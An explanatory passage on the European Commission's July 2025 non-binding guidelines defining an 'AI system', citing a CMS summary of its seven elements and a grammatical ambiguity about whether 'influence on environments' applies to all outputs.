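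The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, dated 29 July 2025, explain how to apply this definition. A summary by the law firm CMS, *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, divides the definition into seven elements. The sixth is the kinds of output, and the seventh is their possible influence on environments. On this reading, the phrase about influence applies to every kind of output, although the grammar of the article would also allow it to apply only to decisions. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* that it will update them as new uses arise.
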